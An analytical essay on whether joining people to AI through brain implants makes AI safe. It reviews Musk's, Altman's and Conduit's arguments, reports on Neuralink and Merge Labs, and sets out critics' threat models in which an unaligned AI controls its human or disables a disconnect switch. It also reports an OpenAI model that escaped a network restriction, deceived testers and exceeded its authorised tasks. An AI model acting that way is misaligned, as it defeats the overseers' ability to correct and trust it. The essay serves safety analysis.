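# Whether Joining a Human to an AI Makes the Combined System Safe

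## What a merged human-AI system is and what it would mean for it to be safe

Merging with AI is the proposal that people should join themselves to artificial intelligence, usually through a device in or near the brain, so that AI does not become a separate rival with its own aims. Silicon Valley calls this "the Merge", which the journalist Ashlee Vance describes in *The Merge* as the point where human and artificial intelligence become a single thing. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has described faster human communication as a way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Device Helps Monkey See Something That's Not There*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes eventually to combine biological intelligence with AI.

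Critics reply that joining a person to an AI with bad aims does not improve those aims, and gives the AI a direct route to the person's intentions. Some people would rather raise human mental abilities without any artificial partner. Others would accept a link between brain and AI only if it stays narrow. These positions are hard to judge between partly because "merge" can mean anything from a better keyboard to the replacement of parts of the mind. In *AI as IA*, a philosophical chapter on using AI to improve human thinking, Erler and Müller (2025) observe that Musk's reasons for merging are clear enough, but how it would happen is much less clear.

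### Alignment and access to the brain

An AI system is aligned when it acts as the relevant people want. Engineers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than writing its goals line by line, so the result can differ from what its developers or users intended. The mismatch can also be deliberate. Erler and Müller describe an AI adviser whose maker programs it to nudge users toward choices that profit the company, even when these conflict with the users' own commitments. This adviser is aligned with its maker but not with its users, so a claim that a system is aligned must specify whose wishes count.

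A brain-computer interface, or BCI, is a device that carries signals between a brain and a computer, in one direction or both. Some BCIs use surgically implanted electrodes. Others record from outside the head, for instance with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity at the scalp. Implants give clearer readings but carry the risks of brain surgery, including bleeding, infection and scarring. Any BCI can also malfunction, and an attacker might hijack it.

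Read access is the ability of a device to record brain activity. Write access is the ability to change that activity, for example by electrical stimulation. In a pair of cases from Erler and Müller, one BCI sounds an alert when it detects that its user has lost concentration, and another stimulates the brain to restore concentration. Both improve attention, but the user can ignore the alert and has no comparable way to ignore the stimulation. Write access can also have more limited effects. A pulse that produces a spot of light in someone's vision changes brain activity but may not change anything the person wants.

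### How closely a person and an AI can be joined

At the loose end of the range, the AI is a separate tool. Erler and Müller note that a calculator helps someone get the right answer without making them better at arithmetic, because it does the task for them. Navigation software and chatbots work in much the same way. They produce an answer, and the user looks at it and decides what to do. Some philosophers, though, argue that a tool in constant use can become part of its owner's mind. A separate tool can still do harm by giving misleading advice, but its influence has to pass through the user's eyes, ears and judgement, and it is usually possible to tell which of them did what.

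With a shared controller that becomes harder. Here the person and the AI each issue a command and the device combines them. In the simplest version,

output = w × (AI's command) + (1 − w) × (person's command),

where w is the arbitration weight, the share from 0 to 1 that the AI's command has in the final output. Take a powered wheelchair with w set at 0.5. The person steers 10 degrees to the left, the AI steers 20 degrees to the right to avoid an obstacle, and the chair turns 5 degrees to the right, a course that neither of them commanded. Software can also shape the outcome earlier, at the stage where it works out what the person's command was. A decoder, the program that translates brain signals into commands, may rely on a prior, meaning what it expects the person to say or do before it looks at the signal. The noisier the signal, the more a sensible decoder leans on the prior.

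A two-way neural link can alter brain activity as well as read it. Erler and Müller call such devices bi-directional BCIs and say they are in research and development. If the link connected an AI to the brain activity in which a person forms plans and preferences, the formula above would no longer be informative, because the AI could detect an intention as it formed, alter it, and receive the altered version as the person's command. An arbitration weight of 0, which in the formula leaves the person in sole charge, would guarantee very little.

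In the closest kind of merger, software replaces mental functions. A program, rather than the brain, might retrieve memories or weigh options. For such a function, there is no longer a separate human command to combine with the AI's.

A merged system is a person and an AI joined so closely that their actions come from both and are hard to attribute to either. The wheelchair fits this definition only weakly, and only during a turn. The proposals that Musk and Altman have made famous go further, using a two-way link, or outright replacement, to join a person's planning and desires to an AI that can pursue goals across many situations. The artificial part of a merged system is its AI component, including any goals or learned tendencies it has.

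Attributing a command to a person can be difficult even without such an AI. Erler and Müller consider a case in which a recording proves that a harmful command began in the user's brain. The command might still have come from an automatic thought over which the user had little or no control. Tracing a command to the user's brain is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the user decided to give it.

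### What the link is for

The philosopher Robert Long divides the ways BCIs might matter for the future of AI into three categories, which are enhancement, merge and alignment aid. He credits the division to an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. Their last category was slightly narrower and covered the use of BCIs to learn human values more accurately.

Enhancement here means raising a person's mental abilities without joining the person to a separate agent that has its own goals. Erler and Müller define it more broadly, as any technological intervention that lifts someone's functioning above the normal range or gives them a capacity that people normally lack. Under their definition, a merge could itself be an enhancement. They also recognise a wider category, intellectual augmentation, which includes devices that improve a person's decisions without changing the person's own faculties.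 The narrower definition of enhancement is more useful for questions of safety because it isolates the case where there is no second set of goals.

In a merge, the AI joins the person and the two act together. When a BCI is used as an alignment aid, the AI stays separate, and the BCI gives the AI's developers data about how people think and what they value, which might make the AI easier to align. Long assumes that an alignment aid needs only read access, while enhancement and merging would also need write access. He suggests that sensors outside the skull might already be good enough for some alignment work, but that anything resembling a merge would take breakthroughs in implantation and materials.

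### Whose values, and at what time

When one person uses one tool, "acts as the user wants" is often a good enough standard. A merged system needs a fuller standard because the link can change the user. The system might count as aligned if it acts on the values the person held before the merge, or if it acts on the values they hold now, with the link in place. Or the standard might also cover the interests of everyone else the system affects.

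Suppose that a translator, Ines, has surgery to get a two-way link to an AI so that she can finish work early and spend the evenings with her children. The AI has a learned tendency to keep its user busy, and over a year it slightly lifts her mood each time she accepts another job. She comes to want the extra jobs and sincerely says so. The system finds them for her, and her children eat with a neighbour while she works. The system is aligned with her present values but has failed by the values she held when she agreed to the surgery.

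Ines has undergone value drift, a gradual change in what a person cares about that they would not have endorsed beforehand. The lack of prior endorsement matters because people also change their minds through argument, parenthood and illness, and few would want a system that held them for life to the opinions they had just before an operation. A workable test of earlier values therefore has to include the person's earlier views about acceptable ways of changing. Ines might have welcomed a good argument for working more, but she would presumably have refused a scheme that rewarded her for it by improving her mood.

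The test of present values has a more serious weakness. A system with write access can pass it either by serving the person's wants or by changing those wants to fit what the system was going to do anyway. The two can look identical from the outside because the person reports satisfaction in both cases. A person's own report is usually among the best evidence of what they want, but if the link is strong enough, that report becomes another output of the system and needs checking too.

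Some existing proposals face this problem even without a merge. Erler and Müller discuss a moral adviser, an AI that would monitor a user's mental states and surroundings and work out what the user's stated values imply. If the user states those values before the adviser starts work, the design is close to a test of earlier values, but it gradually becomes a test of present values if the user keeps revising the statement at the adviser's suggestion.

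A merged system can pass both of the personal tests and still be unsafe for other people. If a swindler's link serves him faithfully and leaves his character unchanged, it passes both, but his victims have no reason to call the result safe. Including other people's interests in the definition of safety means weighing one person's interests against another's, an old difficulty that better hardware will not resolve. But those interests are hard to leave out, because supporters recommend merging as a protection for humanity at large, and showing that users get what they want is not enough to support that claim.

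Whether merging makes anyone safer then depends on whether the combined system takes on the goals of its AI component, and on whether a person stays safe, to themselves and to others, as their abilities grow. The second question arises even without an AI component, because someone with a vastly better memory and much faster thought might come to care about different things or gain power that nobody can check. Answering one question does not answer the other. Even if the human part of a merged system stayed firmly in charge, we would still not know what the human would do with the added power.

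### What devices do in late 2026

Neuralink's main product gives read access to the brain. A surgeon places the company's N1 implant in the skull, and a robot inserts flexible electrode threads into the motor cortex, the brain region that directs voluntary movement. Software then turns the activity there into computer commands. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident, became the first recipient in January 2024. Two years later, Neuralink counted 21 participants worldwide, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiast site's dossier of the company's publications. By 25 November 2026 the figure had passed 30, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), which cited the company's announcement.

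The same announcement said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed Neuralink to start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is a late-stage study that can support an application for approval. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. The permission covers only the trial. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant remains investigational and that even a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market.

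Participants use the implant to move a cursor, click, play video games, write code and draw. Tesla Mag, citing the company, reports that some have typed up to 40 words a minute by linking ten letters to ten imagined fingers, and that one has steered a robotic arm to feed himself. Another trial aims to restore speech.

The AI in these systems is mostly in the decoder. In October 2026 Neuralink said it had trained new decoding models on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. The company transferred one participant's model to another person with 99% of the model's internal settings frozen, and the transferred model outperformed the recipient's existing decoder. The Russian-language report *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026) adds that the company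 has demonstrated a cursor that jumps straight to the target the software predicts, so the user no longer has to guide it across the screen. It also reports a new company record for cursor control of 11.32 bits per second, a measure of how much information the user's selections convey. Neuralink puts the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10. These figures are the company's own. The jumping cursor is a modest form of shared control, in which the person chooses the target and the software moves the cursor to where it predicts that target is.

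Neuralink has no approved write function. Its candidate is Blindsight, an implant that would give blind people some sight by stimulating the visual cortex with patterns derived from a camera on a pair of glasses. The FDA granted it a "breakthrough device" designation in 2024, which speeds up review but is not an approval. In a test that the company made public in June 2025, a monkey looked toward an image that existed only as stimulation at least two-thirds of the time, according to NDTV. Musk has since written that the first human implant will come soon, but Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) reports that he gave no date and that, up to November 2026, the company had reported no implantation in a person. His schedule deserves some caution because he had earlier promised a first human recipient before the end of 2025, according to Clubic's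 *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

Merge Labs is at a much earlier stage. Observer reported that it emerged from secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI and other investors, and Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) gave the same figure in October. The company wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue. It describes its timescale as "decades rather than years", and by October it had not said which clinical or commercial applications it would offer.

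Ultrasound could in principle both read and write neural activity. To read, a device measures sound waves that bounce off moving blood cells, because blood flow rises where neurons are active. To write, it uses ultrasound at other settings to excite or inhibit neurons, as Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) explains. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, puts the spatial resolution of reading at about 100 micrometres but finds that the blood response trails neural activity by one to two seconds. That delay would be awkward for steering a cursor, let alone for a continuous exchange between a mind and an AI. Systems that both record and modulate neural activity are still proofs of concept. Avvenire considers solid results from Merge Labs more than a decade away and expects the hardware to sit beneath the skull, which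 would still require some surgery.

No existing device joins a person to an AI in the strong sense. Infobae reports that only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted BCI through clinical trials, which have enabled them to control computers and robotic arms and to communicate. Arbaugh's implant carries signals about movement from his motor cortex to a program that infers where he wants the cursor to go. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI fused into his brain while other people reach it through chat windows, but that describes Musk's ambition better than it describes the implant.

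## The case that merging makes the AI part of the person

Musk set out that ambition at length in 2017, in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an essay by the blogger Tim Urban. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence by a wide margin, and feared that a small group could monopolise the technology or that the AI could escape human control. He had tried for some time to warn people but, by his own account, had no impact. He saw merging as the alternative to being left behind, which he compared to living as a house cat, and he said that even this would be a good outcome.

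### Musk's argument from bandwidth

Musk first claims that people are already cyborgs. One person with a laptop can out-calculate a skyscraper full of people with calculators, and someone who leaves their phone behind feels as if a limb is missing. Urban adds that a person's capabilities make them a cyborg, whether the equipment sits inside or outside the skull. On this view, an implant would improve a connection that people already have rather than turn them into something new.

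Musk argues that the connection is poor because people send information out slowly. They have gone from typing with ten fingers to using two thumbs, and even speech forces them to reduce a thought to a few words that the listener must interpret. He thinks a direct neural link could raise the rate by many orders of magnitude.

Musk argues that the speed of communication between people and an AI matters for safety as well as convenience. He thinks that if people communicate too slowly, the AI will proceed without them, and that the more separate it becomes, the more likely it is to turn against them. With a fast enough link, the AI would instead become a third layer of the mind. Urban treats the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion and appetite, as the first layer, and the cortex, which reasons and plans, as the second. Musk proposes that the AI would relate to the cortex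 as the cortex now relates to the limbic system.

A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". Similarly, a solution the AI worked out would seem like the person's own idea, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like being in two minds. This made sense to Urban one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he was back to thinking of the AI as something outside him that he communicated with.

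Musk also hopes to spread the power widely, by letting everyone who wants an AI extension have one, so that billions of people would decide the future together. He says a lone Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem, but it would be fine if everyone came from Superman's home planet. Urban expects so many powerful people to keep one another in check. He also thinks humanity is less likely to lose control of AI that is widely distributed and has many different goals.

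This is a reasonable argument against monopoly, but a billion links would not create a billion independent AIs. Urban describes the third layer as a customised system in the cloud, and if a few companies supply the models, one flaw or hostile update could reach every user at once. Urban himself worries that a hacker could change people's votes or identities without their noticing. Wide distribution also protects people from an AI with bad aims only if most other AIs follow their users. Musk's own statement includes that condition, since he expects a desirable outcome to the degree that AI is tied to the will of a large number of humans.

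When Urban pointed out that a person would still think far more slowly than a computer, Musk agreed that a faster link would not solve every problem but called the idea "directionally correct". He wanted the link to arrive before digital superintelligence had developed very far. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities might be using such devices in eight to ten years. As of late 2026, Neuralink's implant is still in clinical trials for patients.

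### Altman's argument from conflict

Altman reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The Merge* (2017), a blog post with the same title as Vance's piece. He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have, and he expects humans and superhuman AI to both want dominance of the planet and beyond. He therefore calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He writes that people and machines should form one team whose members all care about everyone else's well-being.

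Altman's idea of merging is much broader than Musk's. It could involve electrodes in the brain, or people could become "really close friends with a chatbot". A chatbot friend would still be a separate tool with no access to the brain. In 2017, Altman thought the merge was already under way because people got instructions from their phones and social media feeds determined how they felt. He had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to fight it.

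That evidence fits poorly with his conclusion. He says the algorithms optimise for whatever their creators tell them to, in ways no human could work out, and that he finds them very hard to resist. People and software had become closely entangled, but the software still served its creators, so closeness had not given everyone the same goals.

The argument from conflict also has a gap. Rivals stop fighting over a prize if they come to want different things or agree to share it, and joining them physically brings about neither. Mutual care might bring about both, but Altman presents it as something everyone should want without explaining how to produce it.

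### Conduit's plan to read thoughts

Naomi Bashkansky (2026) describes how a merge might look from day to day in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. She explains her move in July to Conduit, a San Francisco start-up that is trying to build such a merge and wants to turn thoughts into text. According to NDTV Profit's *After AI, Mind Reading Is The Next Big Thing For Silicon Valley*, she had spent the previous 18 months on OpenAI's model safety and alignment team. She quotes Musk and Altman, and mentions that Urban's essay drew one of Conduit's founders into neurotechnology.

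Conduit records people's brain activity from outside the head while also recording what they are doing, such as writing. It then trains a model to predict, from the brain activity alone, text with a similar meaning. The company says it collected roughly 10,000 hours of recordings from thousands of people in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*. Bashkansky reports that the model's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the hours of data. Each tenfold increase in data therefore raises the score by the same amount, so matching the gain from 1,000 to 10,000 hours would take another 90,000 hours. The score is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, one representing the model's prediction and the other the target. It therefore tracks closeness of meaning more than exact wording.

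Other researchers' results give some idea of the difficulty. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes a system that reconstructed sentences from magnetic brain scans with an average character error rate of 29%. The volunteers were typing sentences they had memorised, which are presumably easier to decode than a passing thought.

Bashkansky's forecasts go well beyond this. She imagines that in 2027 she will wear a headband while looking over an AI agent's work, and Conduit's model will turn her vague reactions into written instructions. An auto-send setting will pass each instruction to the agent without waiting for her approval. She expects that by 2030 AI companies will be training their models to take in Conduit's encoded brain signals directly, and Conduit will have started work on writing to the brain. By 2035, she predicts, the AI will feel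 like "a sixth sense and another limb". She calls these scenes optimistic but highly plausible. She also has a professional interest in them. NDTV Profit reports that she values the bet on Conduit at over $1 trillion if it succeeds.

In the 2027 scene, she briefly thinks, while making coffee, about what to say to a candidate at lunch the next day, and the agent decides to update a chart so that it is ready to show. This bears on whether the AI would be an extension of her, because she never asked for the chart. She welcomes it because the agent's idea of what would help her happens to match her own. That agreement is an assumption of the scene, and a better headband would not produce it, because a system can read a wish accurately without having any tendency to fulfil it.

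### When a tool becomes part of a mind

Musk's claim that people have already merged with their devices has serious philosophical support. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that the mind can extend beyond the skull. Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape in imagination takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a neural implant that performs the rotation. The implant's work seems as much a part of thinking as mental rotation does, and the button does the same job from outside the head. They conclude that a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head also counts as thinking when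 it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers make a similar claim about beliefs. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. The philosopher Brie Gertler finds this more contentious than the claim about processes. Someone could accept that a calculator is part of a person's thinking and still deny that any of the person's beliefs are outside the brain.

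The argument requires that the resource be reliably available when its owner needs it, and speed plays little part. Otto's notebook qualifies even though writing in it is as slow as the links Musk complains about. The extended mind thesis therefore supports Musk's claim that people are partly merged already, but gives little support to his claim that AI can become part of them only through a much faster link.

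The argument also leaves open whether merging is safe. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The notebook is as much a part of his mind as Otto's is, and he goes to the wrong place because of it. If a stranger changed the entry overnight, the same reasoning would imply that the stranger had changed the twin's beliefs. Otto writes his notebook himself, whereas an AI component would write many of its own entries.

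In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, White, Clark and colleagues (2025) consider smart homes and classrooms that learn about their users and work in the background without an explicit interface. They find that the classical conditions for an extended mind, such as "trust and glue", describe these environments badly. Glue means roughly that the resource is reliably available, and trust means that its user accepts what it supplies without much checking. An AI component would be more like such a room than like Otto's notebook, since it too would learn about the person and act without waiting for a request.

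Clark has also held that the organism remains "the core and currently the most active element" of human thinking, even when that thinking extends into the surroundings. *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, the review in which this remark appears, questions whether a human must always be at the centre. It calls the alternative "human-extended machine cognition", in which people would presumably extend a machine's thinking. If the AI did most of the planning in a merged system, that description might fit better than Musk's.

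### Safety as a property of the whole system

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) treat AI as an extension of human cognition, drawing partly on Clark's 2025 essay *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. They argue that safety cannot come from constraining an external system, because AI already takes part in the attention and reasoning that people would use to supervise it. They base this on a theory called System 0, named to extend the division between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 0 is the filtering that software does before a person starts to think, for example when a recommendation algorithm selects what they will see. A supervisor who sees only what the AI has selected will have difficulty noticing what is missing.

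Gutoreva and colleagues instead propose co-regulation, in which the person and the AI constrain each other. People keep responsibility for goals and value judgements, while the AI recognises patterns and combines information quickly. To protect this division, the researchers want AI systems to show where claims come from, signal uncertainty, make sources easy to compare and prompt users to check when the stakes are high. They worry about "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgement without reflecting on it.

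They consider the objection that people and AI can't really coordinate because they don't share intentions or adapt to each other at similar speeds. They reply that humans often coordinate well despite unequal contributions, as experts and novices do. But a music teacher and a pupil playing a duet both want the piece to go well, and the human and AI in a merged system might lack that common purpose.

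A similar difficulty affects one of their proposed measurements. They suggest gauging how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, meaning how much one set of decisions reveals about the other. Mutual information is symmetrical:

I(H; A) = I(A; H),

where H stands for the person's decisions and A for the AI's. It can be equally high whether the AI follows the person or the person follows the AI, so it shows that the two are tightly joined without showing who leads. Their other suggestion is to record how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions, which comes closer to the question of safety.

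Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that System 0 lacks empirical confirmation. They add that claims developed for chatbots may not hold for AI agents that work over long periods, which a merger with a powerful AI would probably involve. Their position is nevertheless more careful than Musk's or Altman's, because they expect safety to come from deliberate design rather than from closeness itself. But that design still needs a well-behaved AI component, just as an airline that tests its pilots and autopilots together still needs a safe autopilot.

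### The limbic analogy

Musk's argument relies on his comparison with the limbic system to get from fast communication to a shared self. A critic can object that the limbic system is not a cleverer optimiser with rival goals (an optimiser is a system that searches for ways to bring about a particular result). People can live with their cravings partly because cravings can't plan. A craving for sweets can't anticipate a diet and make sure the cupboard is full, but a superintelligent AI could do the equivalent.

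Musk's analogy puts the AI in the place of the cortex and the cortex in the place of the limbic system. Its defenders can reasonably reply that having the more intelligent layer on top has worked tolerably well in the brain. The cortex plans much better than the limbic system, yet it spends much of its time securing food, company and comfort, so a more intelligent layer can evidently serve a simpler one for a lifetime.

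But the cortex has reasons to do this that an AI would lack. It evolved and developed in the same body as the limbic system, and it dies when that body dies. Even with a fast connection to the brain, an AI component would bring tendencies from its training outside that body, and if it ran in the cloud, as Urban describes, it would outlast its user.

The cortex also serves the limbic system less faithfully than the reply suggests. Urban writes that the limbic system pushes people to eat a ninth sweet in a row because it is adapted to tribal life 50,000 years ago, when the next meal was uncertain. He welcomes the neuroscientist Moran Cerf's idea of a brain interface that would separate the pleasure of chocolate cake from the need for nutrition, so that people could enjoy the cake while their bodies received a customised diet. The writer Ramez Naam imagines telling a device to turn down his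 sugar cravings. In these examples the cortex judges the limbic system's wants to be out of date, then satisfies them with a substitute or edits them. That may be harmless with cake, but an AI that stood in the same relation to the cortex might judge a person's considered plans to be equally out of date.

### Being part of someone and sharing their aims

A craving is part of a person but can work against what the person wants, while a good solicitor pursues a client's aims without being part of the client. Whether an AI is part of someone's mind is therefore a separate question from whether it pursues that person's aims. Musk's point about how the AI would feel from the inside is relevant only to the first question.

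That feeling could make the AI's aims harder to check. If its suggestions feel like the person's own ideas, the person has no reason to ask who made them or why. Urban and Naam discuss a future interface that would let people know a fact without knowing whether it came from memory or the cloud. Clark and Chalmers quote a science-fiction novel whose narrator has the same trouble and wonders "what is system and what is Zhang".

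Urban asks whether an AI that thinks better than any human would be content to serve as an extension, and reports Musk's answer that people must become the AI. That answer still doesn't explain the AI's aims, but a supporter could try other explanations. A fast link might let people correct the AI sooner, which helps if they notice the mistake and the AI accepts the correction. It might also give developers better data about what people value, although on Long's account this requires only read access, not a merger. Or it might tie the AI's survival to the person's, but a program with copies in several data centres does not depend on any one user to survive.

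A more promising approach would be to train the AI component on the person's own wants from the start, so that its goals grew out of theirs. Musk and Altman describe no such method. Conduit trains its model on brain recordings, but the model learns to predict what people write, not to pursue what they want. The approach would also face the problem Ines had with her link if the AI could alter the wants it was learning from. The interface Urban describes might allow this, since it could stimulate any part of the brain.

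## The case that the merged system takes on the AI's goals

Supporters of merging have yet to explain why an AI joined to a person would pursue that person's aims. Critics think the proposal fails without such an explanation. The pseudonymous writer niplav makes this criticism in detail in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research, but had looked for a written account of how brain implants would make AI safe, found nothing satisfactory, and was not persuaded by Urban's essay.

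### An argument by cases

niplav assumes that a dangerous AI would be a maximiser, meaning a system that looks for whichever course of action best advances its goal and never settles for a result that is merely good enough. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The AI component of a merged system is aligned with the person, or it is an unaligned maximiser, or it is unaligned without being a maximiser.
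2. If it is aligned, it already acts as the person wants, so merging adds little safety.
3. If it is an unaligned maximiser, a person who can interfere with its actions or goals is an obstacle, and it has a reason to remove or control that person.
4. If it is unaligned without being a maximiser, the outcome depends on its design, and nobody has specified a design that would make the merger safe.
5. So merging does not, by itself, make an unaligned AI safe.

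This conclusion leaves room for safe mergers. It denies only that the joining is what makes them safe.

The claim about aligned AI is the easiest to accept, though it is slightly hasty, because an aligned AI can still misread people, and people change their minds. A supporter of merging could reasonably say that a direct link would help such an AI keep up, much as a carer who can see a patient's face makes fewer mistakes than one who works from written notes. That benefit would depend on the AI already being disposed to help.

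### Why a maximiser would treat the person as an obstacle

The claim about unaligned maximisers rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI built to win at chess and an AI built to run a warehouse have different purposes, but both will do better if they keep running, have more computing power, and keep their current goals. Neither needs to dislike people or value survival for its own sake to have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win games or ship parcels once it is off.

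A small calculation shows when this gives an AI a reason to act against the person joined to it. Suppose its plan is worth V, by its own measure, if nobody interferes, and a smaller amount v if the person does. The person interferes with probability p, and preventing interference costs the AI c. Leaving the person alone has an expected value of

(1 − p)V + pv,

while preventing interference is worth V − c. A maximiser therefore prevents interference whenever

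p(V − v) > c.

If V is 100, v is 20 and p is 0.1, the left side is 8. The AI would act against the person at any cost below 8, even though there was a 90% chance that the person would have left it alone.

A defender of merging can point out that c might be very high. The person has a body, a bank account and legal standing, which an AI might find useful and would lose if it got rid of the person. This is perhaps the best reason to hope that a merged AI would look after its human. But with write access, the AI might be able to keep the person and change what they intend to do, which would end their interference without losing those benefits. On this reasoning, the AI is more likely to control the person than to get rid of them, and the victim might seem healthy and contented throughout.

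niplav considers a design that tries to keep the person in charge by letting them overwrite the AI's plan at any moment. An unaligned maximiser would have a strong reason to take that ability away, because each overwrite could cost it some of what it is pursuing. The designer could try to give the AI a goal that includes respecting the person's veto. If that worked, the AI would be aligned in at least this respect, and the credit would belong to the designer's work on its goals.

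### A route around speech and reasoning

Developers can limit the harm an AI might do by keeping it on computers, away from robots and factories. It would then have to persuade people to act for it to affect the wider world. A person who hears a suspicious request can take time to think, ask a friend or refuse. niplav argues that giving an AI write access to a person's nervous system weakens this protection, because the AI could influence the person without convincing them.

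People have used speech to manipulate each other for as long as they have talked, so humans have plausibly evolved some resistance to it, such as doubting flatterers and remembering who lied to them. Our ancestors never faced a rival who could send signals directly into their brains, so they had no reason to evolve a defence against that. niplav adds that the brain is not divided into sealed compartments, so restricting a link to a small region and low bandwidth may protect the person less than it seems to, while also making the link less useful.

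Fortune (2022) observed that if Musk's two-way implant worked as he hopes, superintelligent machines could use it to control people as easily as people could use it to keep control of the machines. Futurism's *Brain Hacking* reports that 27 experts, including neuroscientists, clinicians and AI engineers, warned in *Nature* that brain-computer interfaces could give companies, hackers and governments new ways to manipulate people.

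The evolutionary argument gives a reason to think that people lack specialised defences against neural interference, but it doesn't show that interference would be easy. An AI would have to know which changes in a particular brain produce which intention, and complex thoughts probably take a different form in each person's neurons. It might have to learn by trial and error on someone who could notice that something was wrong. Experiments would have to establish how much stimulation can change an intention. People also aren't especially well defended against words and images, as Altman's trouble with the internet suggests.

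The complexity of the brain may well protect people from any device that exists now. That protection would weaken as the link between brain and AI improved, because the fast two-way link Musk wants would give an AI the data it would need to learn how one person's brain responds.

niplav accepts that this danger largely disappears if the AI can only read, although it might still learn about human psychology faster. Some manipulation would remain possible through ordinary sight. An engineer who examines an AI's inner workings might see a pattern that the AI had arranged to win sympathy, such as apparent signs of suffering. That could happen to someone with no implant at all.

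### Keeping a way to disconnect

Supporters can answer that the person would keep a switch to disconnect. The switch only helps if the person notices that something is wrong, still wants to disconnect, and can do so in time. Ordinary machine safeguards deal mostly with noticing and timing. Write access threatens the wish to disconnect, which is much harder to protect. Ines, the translator whose link lifted her mood whenever she accepted another job, could have had a working switch and never used it, because she was enjoying her work.

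A better arrangement would take some of the decision away from the connected person. For example, the link could shut down for one week every month, and a friend chosen before the surgery could review her recent decisions with her. During a week off, Ines might have found that the extra jobs had lost their appeal. This arrangement would catch influences that fade when the link is off, but it would be less likely to catch lasting changes, since a year of rewarded habits can alter what someone enjoys even after the rewards stop.

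Disconnecting an AI can also take too long, even when the people in charge have no implants and every reason to act. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The disconnection worked, but two and a half hours would be a long time if the system could affect the mood or judgement of the person who had to disconnect it.

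A disconnect switch is most useful against an AI that makes mistakes but does nothing to prevent correction. An unaligned maximiser would have a reason to interfere with the switch, as with any other means of stopping it. The switch's usefulness therefore depends on which kind of AI people would be joined to.

### AI that is not a maximiser

Training gives today's AI models a mixture of learned tendencies rather than one goal that they consistently maximise, and they sometimes misunderstand a task or abandon it halfway. niplav assumes the AI is a maximiser because there is no satisfactory mathematical description of the alternatives. That reflects a gap in the theory and is weak evidence about the AI that companies sell. If a model has no single goal that it puts above everything else, the case for expecting it to remove or control its human partner is much weaker.

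The argument then has to rely on the claim that nobody has specified a safe design, though niplav sketches some possibilities. In one, the AI shows the person possible outcomes, the link records how desirable each one seems, and the AI searches for the surest way to reach those the person rated highest. In another, engineers identify the part of the AI most likely to go wrong, perhaps its long-term planning, and have a person with an implant do that work instead, leaving the AI to handle only the short-term steps.

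Both ideas are more definite than a promise that the AI will feel like part of the self, but they leave a good deal unsettled. niplav doubts that the brain keeps a person's ultimate values separate from their plans and habits in a form that an AI could use. If the link in the rating design could write to the brain as well as read from it, the AI might get high ratings by changing the person's reactions. The planning design would depend heavily on whether the person could understand the situation well enough to plan for a faster partner, and on what the AI did in the many small steps it still controlled.

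Recent AI models give some evidence on that last point. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and that it did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting to users.

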